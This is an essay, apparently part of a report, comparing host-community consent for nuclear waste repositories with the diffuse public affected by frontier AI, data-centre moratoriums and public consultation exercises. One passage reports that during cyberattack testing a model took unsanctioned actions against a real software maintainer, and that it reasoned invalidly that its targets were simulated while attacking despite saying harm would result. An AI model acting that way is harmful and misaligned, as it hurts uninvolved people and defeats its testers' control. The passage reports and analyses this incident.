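Nuclear jobs cannot be the whole explanation, because Ignace has no nuclear power station and 77 per cent of its voters were in favour. Money is a more plausible reason there. RNA News values Ignace's agreement at only C$170 million, against C$418 million for South Bruce, but Ignace is much smaller. Its offer comes to about C$142,000 per resident, while South Bruce's comes to C$92,000 per eligible voter and less than that per resident. South Bruce almost refused, so the town offered more per person had the larger majority, although two towns are too few to prove that the money caused it.

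Money seems to win over the undecided more readily than opponents. In a 2010 survey, Jenkins-Smith asked people how they would react if a host state received several billion dollars a year. Among those who had opposed a mined repository, 39 per cent became more supportive and 37 per cent less so. Among the undecided, the figures were 42 and 15 per cent. If most members of the Saugeen Ojibway Nation already opposed the project, OPG would therefore have had trouble buying the Nation's agreement, even with a much larger offer.

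Many of them had reasons that went beyond this repository. The Bruce power station had stood on their territory for 50 years, and nobody had asked the Nation's members before building it. Kuntz said after the vote that he had heard a lot of pain in the meetings and that the result had not surprised him. Two members, Biidaabinokwe and Waasekom, had campaigned in *G'ganoonigonaa Zaagigan* (2020) for decisions about nuclear waste to take account of the lake itself. A different company, or one that had asked before building the power station, might have had a better chance with the same people. Trust in the industry is also low elsewhere. In the 2012 American survey, people rated nuclear utilities below the midpoint of a ten-point scale as a source of information about risk.

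The hardest explanation to rule out is that siting bodies give vetoes to communities they expect to agree. Eagle Lake alleges that NWMO left it out because NWMO expected it to refuse. If that happens often, the record of hosts who agreed is weak evidence of how excluded communities would have voted, and widening the boundary has more effect than the record suggests. Kincardine is useful evidence partly because OPG made its promise to a Nation with rights in the territory, whether or not that Nation was likely to agree.

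The risk analyst William Leiss proposed a partial remedy to the Kincardine panel: someone outside both the community and the project should set the boundary early, based on the project's possible effects. That would make it harder for a company to choose who votes. It would also help researchers, because the list of communities would no longer depend on how those communities were expected to answer.

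### Which cases support the claim

Jenkins-Smith and colleagues analysed 269 attempts to build nuclear facilities, most of them reactors, worldwide from the 1950s to 2012. They compared centralised countries with federal ones, where regional governments have more chances to block a project. Allowing for other factors, a facility in a federal country was 4 percentage points less likely to open. The gap was 24 points in a random sample of 53 cases that the researchers studied more closely.

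That is what we would expect if each additional veto gives another chance to stop a project, but the two estimates are far apart, and the smaller one falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The United States also accounts for 115 of the attempts and 37 of the 58 cancellations, so the results may partly reflect something particular to American reactors. Canada is federal too, and all five of its facilities in the data opened. Public hearings and similar events had no detectable effect on whether a facility opened, which matches the experience of the Great Lakes governments that could object but not refuse.

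| Case | Who could refuse | Result | Bearing on the claim that more vetoes bring more refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kincardine | The municipality, then also Saugeen Ojibway Nation | The Nation refused and OPG withdrew | Strong support |
| West Cumbria | Two boroughs and the county | The county refused | Strong support |
| Revell | Ignace and Wabigoon Lake | Both have agreed so far | Against, but NWMO chose both |
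| Sweden | Östhammar and Oskarshamn | Both agreed | Against, but both already had nuclear sites |
| Waste Isolation Pilot Plant | New Mexico bargained over conditions | The plant opened | Against |
| Yucca Mountain | Nevada, unless Congress overrode it | Congress overrode it, then stopped the funding | Unclear |
| Texas and New Mexico storage sites | Neither state, under the federal licences | Neither company built | The formal boundary did not decide it |

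Kincardine and Cumbria are the clearest cases because the smaller host was willing and a further veto ended the process. In both, the people who refused had specific objections to the project, so the veto gave existing opposition the power to stop it.

The New Mexico plant is the best counterexample. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *WIPP lessons for state and local officials*, Carlsbad's leaders supported the project throughout, while state leaders had their own interests but never became firmly opposed, and the federal government negotiated measures to satisfy them. Giving the state real influence did not stop the plant, probably because the state could get safer roads and better emergency services by bargaining but not by refusing.

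Nevada and the private storage sites show that a state can stop a project without a binding veto. A recognised veto may only let such a state refuse sooner, before a company has spent years and billions of dollars. The formal boundary matters most to communities with little other power, such as Melgund, whose refusal would have no effect unless NWMO or the law gave it one.

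## Why does frontier AI have no natural host community?

Melgund had no power to refuse the Revell repository, but its closeness to the site gave it an obvious claim to a say. A frontier AI system, one of the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, has no site in that sense. A company based in California can train it in another state and sell access to it in most of the world, so it is hard to say which community is the host, or whether there is one.

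### Four features that make a host possible

Siting bodies can look for a host community because a repository has four features:

1. It has a fixed place. Once NWMO has dug the tunnels at Revell, it cannot move them.
2. Its harm mostly weakens with distance. Noise fades and a leak becomes more dilute, so the people nearby usually have the most at stake.
3. The siting body can pay for the burden locally. Ignace's residents are a known group with a council that can sign a contract.
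4. A refusal keeps the project out. When Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted no, OPG did not build in its territory.

*A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) argues that communities should always have a veto over a repository, and that the search should start again if nobody agrees. The fourth feature makes this workable, because the waste can stay in its present stores while the search continues.

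Nobody seems to have compared a frontier AI model with a repository in this way. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The review's themes are the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. They do not include the siting of nuclear waste.

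The closest comparison comes from Ashley Finan, who has spent much of her career in nuclear energy. In a blog post for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Finan (2026) argues that AI companies should learn from the nuclear industry's trouble with local communities by talking to residents early and being clear about who pays. But she is writing about data centres, and her nuclear lessons come mainly from reactors.

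### A model can be in many places at once

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that a developer produces by training it on text and other data. Training a frontier model takes many chips, so it needs a physical site. The developer can then copy the weights to other data centres and run the model there too. NWMO would need about 49 years to move Canada's used fuel to Revell, whereas a company can move a model to another country in a day.

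Some developers also publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the models, and nobody, including the developer, knows where all the copies are.

### People outside a test who were affected by it

An incident in July 2026 shows that distance can matter very little. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was measuring several models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI (2026), models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the test. In the most serious case, Mythos 5, a model from the San Francisco company Anthropic, acted against a real software project and its maintainer. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

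Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of the 43 test runs, affecting real people and organisations. The model therefore acted against outsiders, though as far as anyone has found, it did little or no damage.

Nobody could have identified those outsiders in advance by their distance from AISI's offices, Anthropic's headquarters or the computers running the model, because the model reached them through the internet. They had not agreed to the test, and nobody could have asked them to, because nobody knew that the model would act against them.

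AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers had deliberately given the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters. Ordinary customers do not get models in that state, so the result is poor evidence of how often such things happen in normal use.

The incident also points to a problem that extends beyond one model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated versions of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A boundary drawn around one developer would therefore miss much of the risk.

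Many other effects of AI depend more on a person's occupation or language than on how close they live to a data centre. A translator can lose work to an AI system even if the nearest data centre is a thousand kilometres away.

### Whom would a developer pay?

NWMO could pay Ignace because it knew who lived there. An AI developer that wanted to pay the people who bear the burden would first need a list of them, and the July outsiders could not have been on it.

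Ignace's lump sum came to about C$8,300 per resident. At that rate, paying 100 million people would cost C$830 billion. Most people presumably bear a much smaller burden from a given AI model than they would from living near a repository, so the payment could be smaller too. But somebody would have to estimate the burden for each group, and the weighted vote on the invented site failed at that step.

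Paying people after they suffer harm avoids the need for a list. Hatz describes a proposal to adapt nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires it to carry insurance. Anyone harmed by an AI system could then claim compensation, wherever they lived. This would help a software maintainer who had to repair damage. It would do less for the translator, who might never be able to show which system was used to replace their work, and it would give neither of them a say beforehand.

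### What a refusal keeps out

A town that refuses a repository does not get the waste, but refusing a data centre keeps out only the building. The town's residents, schools and employers can still use the same AI models over the internet.

The developer also needs just one willing town. If n towns each accept with probability p, independently of one another, the chance that at least one accepts is

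1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 possible towns has only a 5 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 99.4 per cent. NWMO also benefited from having many candidates when 22 communities came forward, but every community that dropped out of its search stayed free of the waste.

Refusal is even harder once a model's weights are published. In work on controlling computer hardware, Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel. A government can ban a company from offering a service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

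### What towns decide when they refuse a data centre

A data centre itself has most of the features that let a repository have a host community. It stays in one place, its noise fades with distance, its owner can pay the town, and the town can keep it out by refusing it. Towns have therefore been able to act as hosts, and many have turned data centres down.

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data centre that needed the city to annex its land. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. That same month, St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year.

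Far more places followed in 2026. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. Voters chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local ballot measures on data centres decided by 4 November. Such measures are most likely to reach a ballot where opposition is already strong, so the count makes the country look more united than it is.

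Eight of the votes were in Maine, where North Berwick banned data centres permanently (O'Connor, 2026, *8 more Maine towns adopt data center bans in lopsided elections*). In Cromwell, Connecticut, hundreds of people turned out against a plan for the state's largest data centre, and the town imposed a six-month moratorium (Moritz, 2026, *Cromwell enacts six month moratorium on data centers*). Boise, Idaho, adopted a moratorium on "mega" data centres although it had no applications for one.

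Councils have also split over moratoriums or rejected them. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 tie before a 135-day pause passed 7–5. Aurora, Colorado, rejected a data center moratorium while residents shouted "shame" (Harford, 2026, *Aurora lawmakers reject data center moratorium amid resident calls of 'shame'*).

Local governments make these decisions through their legal power over land. The moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma, which runs until June 2027, stops the city from accepting applications for rezoning and building permits. Memphis's draft law lists the effects that worried the city, including electricity demand, backup generators, water, noise and air quality. These effects all come from the building and would be much the same if it were used for ordinary data storage. No town on Greenwood's list gained any power over what a company trains its model to do, how it tests the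 model or who may use it.

Some residents may nevertheless be using the only vote they have to object to AI itself. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes a University of Virginia experiment in which 809 American adults each judged one of four facilities as if it were within ten miles of home. They liked warehouses best and landfills least, and opposed data centres more than nuclear power plants. About 200 people judged each facility, so a small gap between two of them could be due to chance.

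The experiment's more useful result is that data centres were the only facility whose expected benefits rose steadily with distance, from low for the respondents' own area to highest for the country. People judged nuclear plants mainly on safety, but data centres largely on what the town would get out of them. If that is right, better payments might win over some towns, as they may have done in Ignace, but they would do little to persuade people whose real objection is to AI or the companies behind it.

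A host town's decision leaves out the neighbours who share its water and electricity grid, as well as nearly everyone the AI model will affect. The town may not be a strong negotiator for itself either. Liu (2026), in *"Local control" of data centers is a Big Tech con*, argues that underfunded local governments are no match for developers. Developers' defeats in 2026 suggest that Liu underestimates a town's power to refuse a data centre, though the argument may well hold for towns that accept one and then have to bargain over terms.

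States can cover more of the neighbours. In July 2026 New York became the first to impose a statewide pause on new data centers, which will last up to a year, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that the pause applies to projects that need more than 50 megawatts of electricity. The state is using the time to study how data centers affect its grid, water, air quality and climate goals. The state line is a sensible boundary for a dispute about electricity, but New Yorkers will go on using models that run elsewhere.

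### The developer's home state and the users

The state where a developer has its headquarters can regulate the company directly. California, home to several of the leading developers, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest ones to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not require them to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

Treating California as the consenting unit would leave out everyone else in the world. California's interests are also not typical, because the state collects taxes from the AI developers and many of its residents work for them. That puts it in much the same position as the New Mexico governments that backed Holtec's storage site.

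Users have a more direct connection with a model. They can stop using it, and a developer that loses enough customers may change its product, so users as a group have some influence. They also have rights under their contracts and under consumer and data protection law, but none of these rights lets them vote on a release.

But a user who accepts the terms of service accepts them only for herself. An AI system can also affect people who may never have used it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer screens with it, or the maintainer of a software project that it attacks. These people are most like the communities along a repository's transport routes, who also live with a small risk under an agreement between others.

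### The citizens of each country, and everyone

National governments have the strongest legal powers of any candidate. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had made changes. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the European market if the developer breaks the rules.

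These powers resemble a host's veto, but they keep out only the product. A fraudster abroad can still use the model to write to people in Italy. A large market can often get the developer to change the model for everyone, because making two versions is expensive, but a small country that refuses the model may just go without it. Its citizens would then have a nominal vote but almost no influence over a technology that still reaches them.

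A rule based on the country of release also leaves out people in places where the developer never offers the model. That would be a serious gap if a model made cyberattacks easier, since the targets could be anywhere.

The all-affected principle would give everyone in the world a vote on frontier AI, but no institution can hold such a vote. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss it, but neither can stop a company from releasing a model. Even a world vote would leave out people not yet born, although that problem is not necessarily as serious for AI as it is for nuclear waste.

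### How organisers have assembled a public

Nobody can consult everyone, so several companies have consulted a sample of people. The best-known early attempt was Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project. Participants proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals online. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the principles that won broad support, which overlapped by about half with the company's own.

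Meta held a Community Forum on AI chatbots in the same year, and OpenAI paid outside teams to try different methods under a programme called Democratic Inputs to AI. In 2025 OpenAI ran its own survey, which it called collective alignment.

| Exercise | Who took part | Who chose them, and how | What the organiser did with the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Anthropic and its partner, to match the country by age, sex, income and region | Trained an experimental model; later took one principle, on disability rights, into a released one |
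| Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Meta chose the countries; its partners recruited a sample in each | Published the results as advice to the company |
| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Different groups for each of ten teams | Each team chose its own | Used them as research |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | More than 1,000 people in several countries | OpenAI, through a survey | Changed some of its written rules for models |

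Sampling is a fair way to choose which members of a population should speak, since it does not favour people with spare time or strong opinions, but it does not determine which population to sample. Anthropic's participants were all American, although people elsewhere used its models. Meta consulted people in four countries, but people in a fifth would have had as good a claim to be included.

The companies also kept the final decision, so the people in the table had only an advisory role. No company used these exercises to ask whether it should build or release the model at all. Anthropic's own staff wrote the new constitution it published for its models in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. The 2023 exercise therefore had some influence on later models but did not become the company's usual way of making rules.

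It is much easier to choose members for a citizens' assembly, a group of residents who study an issue together and make recommendations, when the question is local. *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2026) proposes such assemblies for communities that may host data centres. It cites an assembly in New York City on the reuse of data during the Covid-19 pandemic. The organisers worked with the public libraries and brought in residents from across the city, which they could do because the city's boundaries were clear.

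Such an assembly could also involve more than a yes-or-no decision. *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) argues that even consent-based siting offers a community a finished design to accept or reject. A data centre's neighbours could help choose its cooling system or power supply before the developer has decided on them. They would still have no reason to think they spoke for the model's users, and neither Verhulst nor Chwalisz suggests otherwise.

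### Does AI need a public of its own?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich thinks much of this effort is misdirected. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that the case for wider public participation in AI decisions is weak, because most of those decisions do not need democratic approval. A state has to justify itself to the people it coerces, but a company designing a product usually does not. Participation also duplicates the work of parliaments and regulators, he says, and takes time and money that poorer people can least spare. A majority may also overlook moral problems. Himmelreich would rather make the agencies that already govern technology more democratic.

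This is close to David Miller's preference for existing communities and has the same advantages. A regulator is accountable to a parliament year after year, while an assembly of 1,000 people disbands once it finishes its report. This approach is a good alternative to having each AI company hold its own small election.

The argument is less convincing for effects that cross borders. Existing institutions can make participation redundant only for the people they represent, and no parliament represents everyone whom a model released in forty countries may affect. The claim about coercion also depends on how the model is used. A chatbot that suggests recipes coerces nobody, but a government that uses the same model to decide who gets a benefit exercises power over the applicants and, under Abizadeh's test, owes them a justification.

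*Democratising AI* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger, Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, also distinguishes several meanings of "democratic" in this debate, namely wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, a wider share of its profits and wider control over decisions about it. These aims can conflict. A developer that publishes its model's weights lets many more people use and modify the model, but it also makes a decision for everyone that nobody can reverse. By the standards of repository siting, consent matters most for decisions of this kind.

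### Repository boundaries were not natural either

One could object that this contrast overstates how natural a repository's host community is. NWMO had to decide that Ignace counted as a host, because geology did not settle the question, and governments in Finland and Britain also had to choose where a host community ends. If people drew those boundaries, they could draw one for AI too.

AI's lack of a natural host community doesn't excuse developers from consulting the public. But the people who disputed the Revell boundary could argue from shared facts. Melgund could measure its distance from the site, Dryden could point to the direction the water flows, and Eagle Lake could offer evidence of where its members hunt. Anyone challenging an AI developer's choice of whom to consult would have far less to measure.

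Defining the affected community by what people do might work for some decisions. Before releasing a model that is very good at cyberattacks, a developer could consult people who maintain widely used software, hospital computer systems or electricity grids. They have an obvious stake, and they know things that a random sample of people would not. But this method works only for dangers the developer can foresee, and a general-purpose model may affect groups that nobody thought to invite.

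### The few governments that control the chips

AI does depend on physical things that somebody can withhold. Advanced chips come from a short supply chain, with crucial steps in Taiwan and the Netherlands and much of the design in the United States. Hatz reports that several authors want to control AI through chips, much as governments control the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb, though they admit chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation.

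This gives a few governments something like a veto over the largest models, but it does not make their citizens the affected public, just as overriding Nevada's objection did not make Congress the affected community. At Revell, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation could block the project and would also bear much of its burden. With frontier AI, the Dutch government can block a shipment of chip-making machines, while people elsewhere, such as a software maintainer in Kenya, bear some of the risk.

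The governments with that power could use it on behalf of others, but the others may not trust them to. One work in Hatz's review describes the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to the same work, rivals are likely to see any AI scheme that makes one country's lead permanent as equally unfair.

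### Some uses of AI do have a local public

A general-purpose model has no natural host community, but one often emerges when an organisation puts the model to a particular use. If a hospital wants AI to help decide which patients a doctor should see first, the people affected are mainly its patients and staff. The hospital has a fixed location, can pay for extra nurses to check the system's advice, and can keep the system out of its wards by refusing it. A patients' council could reasonably claim to speak for most of the people affected.

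Cities can decide about their own departments in the same way. In 2019 San Francisco's elected supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop the police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. Anyone those agencies scanned would have been in the city at the time, though commuters and tourists, like the suburban drivers in Stockholm, had no vote. The refusal worked within the city's authority, but private shops in San Francisco could still use facial recognition on their customers.
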